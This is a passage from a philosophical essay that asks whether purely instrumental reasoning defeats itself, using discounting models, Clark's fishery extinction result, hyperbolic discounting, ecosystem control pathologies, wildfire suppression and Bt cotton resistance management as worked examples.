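Whether a discount factor below 0.5 is extreme depends on the length of a period. With one-year periods, it means she would rather have one sack of wheat now than two next year, and few farmers are that impatient. But at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, a benefit 20 years away has about half the weight of the same benefit today. If heavy watering pays for 20 years before the salt does its damage, ordinary discounting is enough to make her choose it.

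### Whether the fault lies in the goals

One could blame either the farmer's goals or her instrumental rationality for the ruined field. The case for blaming her goals is that the same reasoning would preserve the field if δ were 0.9 instead of 0.4 and nothing else about her were different. Her beliefs are true and her arithmetic is correct, so we can only criticise how little she cares about later years.

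The reason she discounts also matters. A tenant might care equally about every year of her life but have only a 40 per cent chance each year of keeping her lease for another. Her expected totals are also about 16.7 and 18.7, so she waters heavily too. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, and the obvious remedy is a longer lease. Someone who saw only the salted field could not tell whether the person who salted it was impatient or had an insecure lease.

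The other answer is that a theory of rationality is missing something if, by its standards, the impatient farmer makes no mistake. Horkheimer made this complaint about subjective reason, which we can use to calculate with a discount factor of 0.4 but not to judge whether that factor is sensible. Some philosophers think we can judge this by reason. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, held that a benefit's coming later is not in itself a reason to care less about it, although a person may discount it for being less certain. Going hungry next year will be as bad for the farmer as going hungry now, so on Sidgwick's view she is irrational to give it only 40 per cent of the weight. Chappell's requirement that a rational person have at least some concern for their own future is much weaker. The farmer meets it because she does care about next year, though not very much.

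Parfit gave a reason to doubt Sidgwick's stricter view. He thought that what matters in a person's survival is largely psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and that these weaken over time. It may then be rational to care less about oneself in the distant future. He suggested that great imprudence could still be morally wrong, as harming another person is. This fits the farmer at seventy, living on 4 a year because of a decision a much younger woman made. But the connections weaken over decades, and such a slow change can hardly justify a discount of 60 per cent in a single year.

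Sidgwick may have been too strict, but such a steep discount with no reason behind it is hard to defend as rational in any broad sense. The critic still can't use this to show self-defeat. It means that the farmer has a bad goal, but the critic needed to show that she would fail to achieve it.

### Clark's extinction result

In two papers of 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a rational owner with sole control of a fishery could fish it to extinction. Economists had once thought that a single owner's self-interest would protect a living resource. In 1962, James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a private owner of a fishery would never reduce the fish below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however heavily he discounted the future. Clark had already disputed this in 1971. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries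 Economics*, call the extinction he described "the ultimate in asset stripping". His *Science* paper, quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), argued that an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" because it was more profitable. The argument was mathematical and did not describe how fishing companies behave.

The simplest version assumes a constant price and no cost of catching fish. Let x be the stock in tonnes. Without fishing, it grows each year by

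F(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

Here r is the growth rate when the stock is very small, and K is the capacity, the stock at which growth stops because the sea can support no more fish. Growth is zero when the stock is 0 or K, and greatest when it is K/2. An owner whose catch always equals the growth can keep the stock at any level he likes.

Suppose he considers taking one more tonne and keeping the stock one tonne lower from then on. The sale brings in the price p, and at a discount rate of ρ this is worth the same as an income of ρp a year for ever. In exchange, he gives up the growth that the extra tonne would have added each year. That growth is F′(x), the slope of the growth curve, and it is worth pF′(x) a year. He gains by taking the tonne as long as F′(x) is less than ρ, so the best stock is the one at which they are equal:

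r(1 − 2x/K) = ρ, which gives x* = (K/2)(1 − ρ/r)

If r is 8 per cent, the best stock is K/4 when ρ is 4 per cent and zero when ρ is 8 per cent or more.

Suppose K is 100,000 tonnes and the owner starts with 50,000 tonnes of fish. If he keeps them all, he can catch 2,000 tonnes a year forever. If he sells 25,000 tonnes at once and invests the money at 4 per cent, the interest is worth 1,000 tonnes a year and the remaining fish still yield 1,500, so his income rises to the value of 2,500 tonnes a year. If investments pay 8 per cent, he does best to sell all the fish, because the interest alone is worth 4,000 tonnes a year.

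This owner need not be impatient. He may care about his income in thirty years as much as his income today, as Sidgwick thought he should, and discount future income only because money grows elsewhere. He destroys the fish stock because he does not depend on it and can exit to investments that replace what the fish provided. He suffers neither goal defeat nor harm, although the fish are gone, along with everything other people might have valued in them.

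The same rule can also require considerable restraint. *A Simple Linear Model for the Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resources* (Clark and De Pree, 1979) shows that an owner should fish the stock down as fast as he can when it is above x*, and stop fishing when it is below x* until it recovers. A patient owner who buys an overfished stock would therefore close the fishery.

### When the last fish is expensive to catch

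Catching fish usually costs more as they become scarcer. If boats search at random and the fish are spread evenly, catching a tonne costs c/x, where x is the stock and c is a constant. An owner then loses money on every tonne once the stock falls below c/p. With no discounting, Clark and De Pree give the best stock as K/2 + c/(2p), which is larger than the stock that yields the biggest catch. The owner accepts a slightly smaller catch because the larger stock makes each tonne cheaper to take.

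The table uses their general formula, with K still at 100,000 tonnes and r still at 8 per cent. It assumes that fishing breaks even when the stock falls to 10,000 tonnes.

| Discount rate | Best stock with no catching cost (tonnes) | Best stock with costs that rise as fish get scarcer (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| 4% | 25,000 | about 36,800 |
| 8% | 0 | 25,000 |
| 16% | 0 | about 16,300 |

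A higher discount rate still leads to a smaller stock, but in this model no discount rate makes extinction profitable. Even an owner who cared only about this season would stop fishing once the stock fell to 10,000 tonnes. How far he fishes it down depends on which costs he still has to pay. In *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979) consider an owner who has bought boats that he cannot resell. Only the running costs now affect his decisions, so it pays him to fish the stock down further than if he still had to buy the boats.

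Extinction becomes possible again if costs rise but the last animal is still worth catching. Some fish gather in dense schools, so boats can find them easily even when few are left. An owner in this position has two reasons to leave a tonne in the sea, because it breeds and because it makes the rest cheaper to catch. If c(x) is the cost of catching a tonne from a stock of x, the condition for the best stock becomes

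F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = ρ

The first term, the return from breeding, is never more than r. The second, the saving in costs, is positive because costs fall as the stock rises (c′(x) is negative). If costs rise ever more steeply as the stock shrinks but always stay below the price, the second term cannot exceed r either. A discount rate above 2r is therefore enough to make extinction the most profitable choice, the stricter condition Munro and Sumaila attribute to Clark. Between r and 2r, whether extinction is the most profitable choice depends on how costs rise as the stock shrinks.

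Clark applied this condition to blue whales in yearly steps, which requires 1 plus the discount rate to exceed the square of the yearly growth factor. With an estimated growth rate of 10 per cent a year, the threshold is 1.1² − 1, or 21 per cent, a high rate for a business to use. But the growth rate may have been much lower. In *Über die ökonomische Nutzung der antarktischen Bartenwale*, a study of Antarctic whaling, Wacker (1987) cites an estimate from Clark's 1976 book that the protected whales were increasing by about 4 per cent a year. That lowers the threshold to 8.16 per cent, a far more ordinary rate. Wacker adds that whalers who are unsure of next year's price or expect stricter rules have a reason to discount more heavily.

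These figures show what a single owner might have done, but nobody owned the blue whales, and fleets from several countries hunted them. Blue whales fell from two thirds of the Antarctic whale catch in 1928–36 to just under 5 per cent in 1956–57. A profit-seeking owner might have treated some whales better than the competing fleets did. *Saving the Whales* (Allen and Keay, 2004) examined the early Dutch hunt for the eastern Arctic bowhead and found that, on common modelling assumptions, policies aimed only at profit could have saved these whales.

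Economists still disagree about how often fishing a species to extinction would be profitable. In 2007, Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn examined four fisheries that catch two kinds of tuna, tiger prawns and orange roughy. According to the University of Washington, they found that fishing starts to lose money long before the stock is gone, and that once the fish were plentiful enough, landing the same or a slightly smaller catch took 20 to 30 per cent less effort. They concluded that conservation and profit go together, at least where fishermen have secure rights to a share of the catch.

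Clark and his colleagues replied that this depends on the relation between effort and catch. As Munro and Sumaila report the exchange, both sides wrote the catch as

h = qE^α x^β

where h is the catch, E is fishing effort, and q is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the catch responds to effort and to the size of the stock. Clark showed that if α + β is more than 1, extinction is never the most profitable choice, whatever the discount rate. If it is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. The reason is that, when α + β exceeds 1, the cost per tonne of catching just the yearly growth rises without limit as the stock approaches zero. The estimates by Grafton and his colleagues for one of their own four fisheries gave a sum of exactly 1. Their evidence therefore supports the view that extinction is often unprofitable, but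 not that it must be.

A fall in prices can also protect a stock, since an owner who sells a whole population at once may flood the market. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the harvest. They found that when the discount rate is above the growth rate, extinction is then optimal only if the stock starts out small. Munro and Sumaila point out that a manager who values the existence of a species, as well as the income from it, can have enough reason to keep it even when the last animal is cheap to catch.

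In all these models, the owner compares extinction with restraint and chooses whichever serves his goal better. The models differ on how often he would choose extinction, but in none of them would he have served his goal better by reasoning less well.

### Restraint that never starts

The discounting so far has been at a constant rate, so the relative weight of two dates doesn't change as they get closer. An owner who decides today to leave the fish alone next year will still want to do so when next year comes, unless he learns something new. Many people's preferences do change as the dates get closer. Someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but also prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. He is most impatient about the nearest delay, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting.

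Suppose a farmer has five seasons left before she retires, after which she will live on the rent from her field. Each season of heavy watering adds 4 to that season's income and takes 6 off the rent she will receive in retirement. She gives the current season full weight and everything later half weight.

This spring, heavy watering gains her 4 now and loses her 6 later, which she counts as 3, so she waters heavily. Next spring's gain and loss are both in the future, so she counts them as 2 and 3, and she sincerely plans to hold back. But when next spring arrives, the gain counts as 4 again and she waters heavily, as she does every year until she retires. By then she has gained 20 and lost 30. Even by the weights she had in the first spring, the total is 4 + ½ × 16 − ½ × 30 = −3, so she would have preferred holding back in all five seasons to watering heavily in all five.

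Hepburn, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Resource Collapse*, found the same pattern in a model of a planner managing a renewable resource. The planner always intends to lower consumption but never does. If the stock is close to the smallest population that can survive, and its growth rate lies within a certain range, it collapses and the planner doesn't foresee it. Hepburn suggests that this could explain the collapse of the Peruvian anchovy and Atlantic cod fisheries. Postponed restraint may have contributed, but the model doesn't show that it did, and there were other factors: many boats shared those fisheries, a strong El Niño hit the anchovy, and scientists overestimated how many cod were left.

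Hepburn's planner fails because it has a false belief about its own future conduct, so its failure is not self-defeat in the strict sense. The farmer also has a false belief of this kind, since she wrongly expects to stop next year, but it doesn't explain her failure. Each spring, the 4 outweighs the 3 whether or not she will hold back later, so she would water heavily even if she knew she would do so in all five seasons.

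This makes her the best candidate so far for a single agent whose instrumental rationality defeats itself. She has true beliefs about the field, carries out her choices without error, and is not unlucky. Each spring she does what best achieves her aims at that time, yet judged by her aims in any of the five springs, the outcome is worse than if she had always held back. Her case is one of Parfit's Intertemporal Dilemmas, like the untidy room.

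The three-line proof still holds, but it applies only to S, the set of acts she can choose at one time. In the first spring, she can choose to hold back that year but not in all five years, because she will decide about the other four later, with different weights. S therefore does not include holding back in all five years, which would serve her better.

One could reply that the farmer acts like five owners who take turns with one field, each leaving the damage to the next, rather than like a single rational agent. On this view, being rational over time includes carrying out one's plans unless there is a reason to revise them. The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that people need fairly stable plans to coordinate what they do at different times. The farmer learns nothing new between one spring and the next, yet she abandons her plan every year. If that is irrational, her losses come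 from a lapse in rationality, not from instrumental rationality defeating itself.

It is not obvious why last year's plan should have this authority over her. Persichina's *Present Bias in Renewable Resource Management and Agent's Welfare* describes such cases as a conflict between an agent's long-run benefit and her short-run desire, which suggests that the plan represents what she really wants. But her wish for a big harvest this spring is also hers. The Instrumental Theory, which ties reasons to present aims, gives her no reason to prefer the aims she had a year ago. The theory is therefore open to self-defeat here unless a defender rules out her behaviour by adding a requirement of consistency over time. That requirement is reasonable, but it goes beyond choosing the means that best serve one's present goals.

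The case gives environmental critics less support than they wanted, because the cause is the way her impatience changes as a date approaches, which also leads people to put off going to the dentist. The problem also has an instrumental remedy if she can bind herself. Suppose she can lease her surplus water to a neighbour for the last four seasons, at no cost to herself. She would sign the lease in the first spring, because by her weights at that time, watering heavily only that year is worth 4 − 3 = 1, while watering heavily every year is worth −3. Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou, in *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate*, likewise found that a plan to fish heavily now and less later can be feasible and optimal if the planner stays committed to it. If the planner keeps restarting the calculation, the stock can fall so low that the best remaining policy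 is to catch every fish.

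## An agent whose picture of the environment is incomplete

The fishery owner and the impatient farmer both knew what their control would do, but most real controllers have to guess. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 faces the earlier choice between restraint, worth 100 in total, and control, but doesn't know whether control does lasting damage. If it does, control is worth 52. If it doesn't, the yield stays at 16 for ever and control is worth 16/(1 − 0.9) = 160.

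If the agent gives damage a probability of p, the expected value of control is

160(1 − p) + 52p = 160 − 108p

This is more than 100 whenever p is below 60/108, or about 0.56. An agent that puts the chance of damage at 0.1 expects about 149 from control, so it takes control. If the damage turns out to be real, it gets 52, about half what it would have had by holding back.

That is goal defeat, but whether the agent was unlucky or mistaken depends on how good its estimate was. Suppose a hundred agents each control a similar environment, and all put the chance that it is fragile at 0.1. If ten of the environments are fragile, the agents get 149 on average, and the ten who lose were unlucky. If seventy are fragile, the average is about 84, and the estimate was badly wrong. Neither bad luck nor a false belief is self-defeat in the strict sense.

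A critic could answer that this defense of instrumental rationality is too generous if control itself tends to produce the low estimates. Bateson thought that purpose keeps people from seeing the circuits that matter. We can reach a similar conclusion without his psychology, because control changes the agent's evidence.

Suppose a new manager takes over a fishery and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is fragile. She knows that where nobody smooths the catch, it swings widely in 80 per cent of fragile fisheries and in 20 per cent of sturdy ones. Her own records show a steady catch, but only because her predecessor adjusted the fishing every year to keep it steady. If she overlooks this and treats the calm as good news, her estimate falls to

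(0.6 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

With the payoffs above, she now chooses control. She should have stayed at 0.6 and held back, because the steady catch was no evidence about whether the fishery was fragile. It would have been steady either way. A better reasoner would avoid this mistake, but the mistake isn't random, because it is easiest to make where control has worked best.

### How control can succeed and then fail

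The ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, described how public agencies could make this kind of error and then worsen it. An agency begins by trying to stabilize something people want from nature, such as timber supply or a river's level. They write that it assumes the problem is "well-bounded, clearly defined, relatively simple". At first it gets the results it wanted.

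The agency gets them by narrowing the natural variation. Foresters put out small fires and spray insects before they spread, and engineers hold back minor floods. But the variation was often useful. Small fires, for example, leave a patchwork of old and young trees, so an insect outbreak that destroys one patch may stop at the next. As the patches grow more alike, the forest loses resilience, which is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before it changes into a different state. The agency doesn't notice this loss because it measures timber, which is still plentiful.

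Success also changes the agency, which cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on doing the same job more efficiently. This may be reasonable given what it believes. Suppose a survey could show the agent in the numerical example for certain whether control does damage. If the agent puts the chance of damage at 0.5, it expects 106 from control without the survey and 130 with it, because it would hold back if the damage were real. The survey is therefore worth up to 24 to it. If the agent puts the chance at 0.1, the survey raises its expected payoff only from 149.2 to 154, so the survey is worth at most 4.8. An agent that is badly overconfident that control is harmless therefore sees little reason to find out.

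Meanwhile, other people come to depend on the control. Companies build pulp mills and developers build suburbs assuming it will continue, and they demand more of it when trouble appears. Then a drought, fire or insect outbreak that the system would once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" to avoid this: managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. They did not think further regulation could solve the problem. They accepted that people had gained a great deal from controlling nature, so their complaint was about a style of control.

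### Four causal paths

This account makes several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, separated them by comparing Holling and Meffe's paper with James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) and a 2006 review by the anthropologist James Acheson, and found four causal paths.

The enabling path explains why anyone attempts such control. A strong central authority with great faith in planning governs people who have little power to resist, and it employs experts who have a professional interest in certain solutions. On the panacea path, the authority applies one solution everywhere, including places where it doesn't fit. Specialists who brought the Green Revolution's farming methods to Bali, for instance, disrupted the irrigation practices that local farmers relied on to control pests. Holling and Meffe concentrate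 on the suppression path, in which control removes variation and, with it, resilience. On the lock-in path, managers respond to the resulting damage with more of the same control.

Cox takes an example of lock-in from Scott. German foresters planted woods with a single species of conifer, and later found that the woods lacked much of the life that had kept them healthy. They went on planting a single species, but put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to look after.

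The panacea path is less useful to the critic of instrumental rationality than it looks, because it describes control that fails at its own task, as with the bather who can't get the shower right. The suppression path is much closer to self-defeat, because control there does harm by succeeding at its task.

Cox did not test any of the paths, but he wanted to state them precisely enough for other people to test. SESMAD's *Failure of centralized control*, an entry in a database of theories about environmental management, lists five works in support of the general theory, including Scott's book and John McPhee's account of American attempts to control the Mississippi. But a writer who wants to explain failure naturally looks for cases of it, and Scott says in his subtitle that his book is about schemes that "have failed". Such cases are good evidence that the paths exist, but we can't use them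 to estimate how often control follows those paths.

The US Endangered Species Act, which Cox mentions, may be a counterexample. Officials often manage for a single species under the Act. Under the theory, such a narrow goal is risky, but a species needs its habitat, so protecting the species may also protect the rest of its ecosystem. Cox adds that private companies and local communities get locked in too, so taking control away from the state isn't enough to fix the problem.

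### Smoothing a lake, a fishery and a pasture

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested the suppression path by simulating three ecosystems that can each settle into a good state or a bad one. For each ecosystem, they compared the outcomes with and without a manager smoothing out the fluctuations of the last few years.

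The first model is based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae. In the model, the water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters the lake each year, and it becomes permanently murky above 1.84 grams. Between those figures, the lake goes through cycles. The simulated manager runs a sewage works and adjusts its discharge slightly to cancel out recent shocks. This reduced fluctuations lasting less than about six years but increased slower ones, and the lake lost its clear water at lower phosphorus levels than it would have without the smoothing.

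Slow fluctuations are more dangerous because bad years come in a row. If four yearly shocks move a stock by +1, −1, +1 and −1, the stock never gets more than 1 away from where it began. If the same shocks arrive in the order +1, +1, −1, −1, it gets 2 away, which may be enough to cross a threshold.

In the second model, a manager adjusts the total catch of fish to keep it even from year to year. With this smoothing, the fish population collapsed at a lower rate of harvesting than when the manager left the catch alone. This was partly because smoothing slightly raised the average catch, but the population also collapsed sooner when the manager smoothed only the natural shocks and did not adjust the rate of harvesting.

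The third model is a dry pasture with cattle, grass and woody plants. A manager who steadied the supply of grass by clearing the woody plants lost all the grass at a stocking density the pasture could otherwise have supported. Another manager controlled the pasture just as much, but cleared the woody plants in a pattern that damped the slow fluctuations and let the grass vary more from year to year. She had plenty of grass at every density tested. This result is more favorable to control than the usual summary of the theory would suggest.

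Carpenter and colleagues point out that smoothing also destroys information. Fluctuations usually grow as an ecosystem approaches a threshold, so a manager who suppresses them loses a warning, like the new manager with the steady catch. Their real example of control that was too narrow is the Goulburn–Broken region of Australia. Farmers there developed a standard system of irrigated cash crops that coped well with changes in weather and prices, but salt built up in the groundwater until the whole region was close to a threshold.

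The three models are fairly simple, and the authors say their conclusions rest on a limited family of models. The simulated managers follow a fixed rule without comparing it to alternatives, so they represent some agencies fairly well but not an ideal instrumental reasoner. A manager may even be right to smooth if people badly need a steady supply now and can bear a greater risk later.

### Putting out fires

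Fire suppression is a familiar example of control that is thought to defeat itself. When crews put out a fire in a dry forest, they leave behind wood and undergrowth that can feed a worse one. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) studied a different effect, which they call the "suppression bias", in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. Crews can put out mild fires much more easily than fierce ones, so the fires that remain are mostly fierce.

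They simulated the same fires under five policies. Under the first, crews did nothing. Under the next three, crews reached each fire after four hours, two hours or one hour, and stopped mild burning more often than intense burning. Under the last, which the researchers call progressive suppression, crews let mild fires burn and concentrated on the more intense ones they could still contain. For each policy, the researchers ran 1,000 ignitions at each of 25 levels of dryness and repeated this 40 times, for a total of five million simulated fires. They then did the same for 25 levels of fuel.

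In the model, the most aggressive suppression policy more than doubled the share of each fire that burned severely, compared with no suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, as much as 102 years of climate change would have raised it. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent under no suppression. Progressive suppression reduced the severe share by 15 to 17 per cent.

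Suppression in this model only removes fire, so it can raise the share of burned land that burns severely without adding any severely burned acres. Suppose that 80 acres would have burned mildly and 20 severely, and that crews save 70 of the first and 5 of the second. The severe share rises from 20 to 60 per cent, although five fewer acres burn severely. Kreider and colleagues say that suppression reduces the total area burned. They also found that, with suppression, this area doubled every 14 years as the climate dried, compared with every 39 years without it, but grew from a lower base. In the model, suppression therefore achieves the goal of an agency that wants less land to burn, but not of one that wants the ecological benefits of mild fires.

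Suppressing fires today makes later fires worse by leaving more fuel to burn. The model leaves this out because no simulated fire affects a later one, so the authors think their results are conservative. The bias could still do harm by changing what people believe. If nearly every fire they encounter is a disaster, they are less likely to support letting any fire burn. Here again, control removes the evidence that might have led people to use less of it.

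Evidence about fuel has to come from real forests, and it is mixed. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (2025) compares recent fires with the scars that old ones left on trees. Fire burned 6 per cent of the sites in 2020, which people remember as a record year, compared with 29 per cent in 1748. The paper reports abundant evidence that recent fires are more severe than past ones, although they are not more extensive. *Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity* (2025) estimates that deliberate burning reduced the severity of the 2020 wildfires in the western United States by 16 per cent. CPR's *Study* (2026) reports that two fires in 2012 and 2019 halved the density of trees in an Arizona wilderness, but *Resource objective wildfires shifted forest structure and fuels toward pre-fire-exclusion conditions* (2025) reports that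 the density was still six times higher than in the past.

By contrast, *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* found no relation between the number of years since a grove last burned and the share of severe fire in it, and puts more weight on weather. NRFSN, a network for fire science in the northern Rockies, notes that fires managers allowed to burn were less severe than fires they fought, but also burned in milder weather and more remote places. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether suppression makes fires more severe. *Trends and Gaps in Prescribed Burning Research* describes two studies of ponderosa pine that disagree about whether suppression leaves more young trees for a fire to climb, apparently because of differences in past logging or grazing. In a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change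 Affect Wildfire Regimes* found that strong, active suppression could cut the area burned by up to about 89 per cent.

Suppression has probably made fires worse in many dry forests that used to burn often, but it is much less clear that it has done so everywhere. In the United States, the politics do look like lock-in. California aimed to burn or treat 400,000 acres a year by 2025, but National Forest Advocates, a campaign group, puts the total for 2024 to 2025 at 63,551 acres. The group also reports that the federal government planned to continue its "full suppression strategy" in 2026, and that a committee of Congress had approved a bill requiring federal agencies to put out fires within 24 hours of detecting them. For an official with houses to protect this summer, suppression may be the right choice in the short term.

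### Dividing a problem into parts

John Dryzek thinks the trouble extends beyond particular agencies. In *Complexity*, a chapter first published in 1990, Dryzek (2018) argues that action based exclusively on instrumental rationality can achieve very little in a complex environment. Readers of the sociologist Max Weber had generally assumed the reverse, that a more complex society needs more refined instrumental reasoning.

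Dryzek first criticizes the habit of dividing a problem into parts and giving each part to a specialist. This works only if the parts don't affect one another much. Suppose an estate produces 10 sacks of wheat an acre. One adviser tests extra irrigation and gets 13. Another cuts down a belt of trees to let in more light and gets 12. The owner adds the two gains, makes both changes, and expects 15. Both tests were accurate, but she gets 6, because the trees had been drawing water out of the ground, and without them the extra irrigation brings salt to the surface.

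She could have tested the two changes together. But 20 possible changes have more than a million combinations, too many to test, so she has to assume that most of them don't matter. This is often true. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that complex systems tend to consist of parts whose internal connections are much stronger than the connections between them, which is why dividing problems up works as often as it does. Her assumption fails when a connection she had no particular reason to suspect does matter.

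Dryzek also doubts that modelling the whole system or bringing experts together in a structured way would be enough, and he thinks open public discussion can do more. He may well be right, since a farm worker who remembers where the ground used to be wet might know about the one combination that matters. But an owner who asks the worker for that reason is looking for a better means to her end. Dryzek concedes that people need not give up instrumental rationality altogether, and argues only against relying on it alone. His argument is a good reason to consult more people, but a weaker reason to think that instrumental rationality defeats itself.

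### Learning while controlling

Adaptive management is a method for controllers who know that their picture of the environment is incomplete. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, defines it as carrying out policies as experiments, and says it starts by admitting that people don't know enough to manage ecosystems. The method is still instrumental reasoning, because the agent chooses an action partly for its immediate results and partly for what the agent will learn from it.

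To see what this is worth, suppose that the agent in the numerical example has ten separate fields. It tries control on one field for one period and holds back on the other nine. Any damage is visible by the end of that period. If the test field is damaged, the agent continues to hold back on the other nine. If not, it extends control to all ten. The table gives the expected value per field.

| Chance of damage | Restraint on all ten | Control on all ten | Control on one field first |
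|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 149.2 | 148.7 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 127.6 | 136.8 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 95.2 | 119.0 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 57.4 | 98.2 |

The experiment is the best choice when the agent estimates the chance of damage at between about 0.11 and 0.92. At 0.1, it is very slightly worse than going ahead everywhere, but it uses up only half a unit and would save the agent from disaster if its estimate were badly wrong. An agent with even a little doubt about its estimate would therefore run the experiment.

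Few real cases are this convenient. Salt may take decades to appear, and there is no second atmosphere to experiment on. Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2019), in *How Does Knowledge Infrastructure Mobilization Influence the Safe Operating Space*, point out that managers often have to act on incomplete or biased knowledge before a critical moment. Lee adds that good experiments are slow and expensive, that organisations reward managers for pursuing their objectives steadily rather than for being surprised, and that people whose livelihoods are at stake may resist. He concluded that adaptive management had so far been more influential as an idea than as a practice.

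In *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, Holling and Sundstrom (2015) describe failures and successes of adaptive management. In the Florida Everglades, scientists came to understand the system well, but four levels of government were involved and no leader could keep the experiments going. In New Brunswick, where researchers studied outbreaks of spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers, foresters did carry out the experiments. The Swedish city of Kristianstad responded to a serious flood with a plan that included its wetlands, instead of the usual dykes and drainage. Holling helped to invent the method, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is frank about the failure in the Everglades.

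Engineers also cope with ignorance through robust control. They look for a policy that works tolerably well across a range of possible models, even if it isn't the best for any one of them. In the numerical example, control might bring only 52, while restraint always brings 100. An agent that wants to protect itself against the worst case will therefore hold back, however unlikely it thinks the damage is.

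But an agent can prepare only for the cases it has thought of. Suppose there might also be a pest that only intensive control can suppress. If it arrives, restraint is worth 40 and control 120. The worst result of restraint is now 40, while that of control stays at 52, so an agent following the same rule would now choose control. In 2007, John Anderies and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a fishery model. Policies that were less sensitive to mistakes about the biology of the fish were more sensitive to mistakes about the economics.

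In a linear system, where effects are proportional to their causes, a controller that reduces the variance at some frequencies must raise it at others, so that the sum of the logarithms of the variances stays the same. Carpenter and colleagues compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when pushed down in another. If fast and slow fluctuations each begin with a variance of 1, halving the fast variance doubles the slow variance, and the total rises from 2 to 2.5. This theorem has no equally general counterpart for ecosystems, which are not linear, but a rice irrigation system at Pumpa in Nepal seems to show the same pattern. It coped very well with the fluctuations its users knew, but became vulnerable to long-term changes in the climate and in the arrangements for managing water.

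This is a serious objection to anyone who promises control that is safe against everything. But it doesn't favour less instrumental reasoning, because restraint also leaves an agent vulnerable, for example to drought if it never irrigates.

### A pest that evolves

Unlike a lake, a population of insects can adapt to its manager. The pink bollworm is a caterpillar that eats the seeds inside cotton bolls, where sprays can't easily reach it. In 1996, farmers in Arizona began planting cotton genetically engineered to make a toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. The toxin killed nearly all the bollworms that ate it. The few survivors were resistant, and killing more of the others increased the advantage of resistance.

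Scientists foresaw this, and American regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton as a refuge for insects that the toxin could kill. A bollworm generally needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive on Bt cotton. If 1 per cent of the copies in the population are resistant, about one bollworm in 10,000 has two of them, so 100 out of a million survive. Without a refuge, these survivors can mate only with one another, and all their offspring are resistant. If a refuge supplies 10,000 ordinary moths, about 99 per cent of the resistant moths will mate with one of these, and most of their offspring will inherit a single copy and die on the Bt cotton.

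Leaving a refuge is a form of restraint, since the farmer could have planted Bt cotton there too. It also fits Holling and Meffe's Golden Rule, because it preserves variation that the control would otherwise remove. The people who designed the refuges chose this restraint by ordinary reasoning about means and ends, and resistance stayed rare in Arizona for the next decade.

India approved Bt cotton in 2002 and required refuges, but few farmers planted them. By about 2009, bollworms in the state of Gujarat had become resistant to the original toxin. Farmers were already switching to cotton with two toxins, and within several years the insects were resistant to both. This looks like the lock-in path, because farmers added a second technical solution to the first and left the cause in place. They probably suffered goal defeat compared with planting Bt cotton alongside refuges, which is the fairer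 comparison. They may not have done worse than if they had never planted it, since it gave them some very good years. The regulators understood the danger, so the mistake wasn't one of ignorance. A farmer who plants a refuge pays for it himself but shares the benefit with his neighbours.

Arizona's next programme doesn't fit the theory. From 2006, the publicly run programme released billions of sterile pink bollworm moths from aeroplanes, and farmers could plant as much Bt cotton as they liked. A resistant moth that mated with a sterile one left no offspring, so the sterile moths served the same purpose as the refuges. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the state's population of pink bollworms had fallen from more than two billion in 2005 to zero in 2013. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the insect eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas. Farmers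 also needed far less insecticide.

This was more control, run centrally and aimed at a single target. Holling and Meffe would have expected trouble, but the programme avoided two of the steps in their account because its scientists kept monitoring for resistance and had a correct model of how it spreads. The pink bollworm was also unusually easy to control. It was an invader in America that lived almost entirely on cotton, in a dry region where the fields are isolated from one another. A native insect with many wild food plants could have bred elsewhere.

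## When the attitude of control does the damage

The scientists who rid American cotton of the pink bollworm understood what their control would do. An agent with such knowledge has a good answer to most of the arguments so far, because it can avoid acts it knows will cause harm. But a critic can grant an agent perfect foresight about every act and still object to its attitude. If some goods are available only to people who don't treat everything as a means, an agent that does will miss them.

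### What trying can't achieve

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed "states that are essentially by-products", such as sleep and spontaneity. These states come about only as side effects of things people do for other reasons, because trying to bring them about gets in the way.

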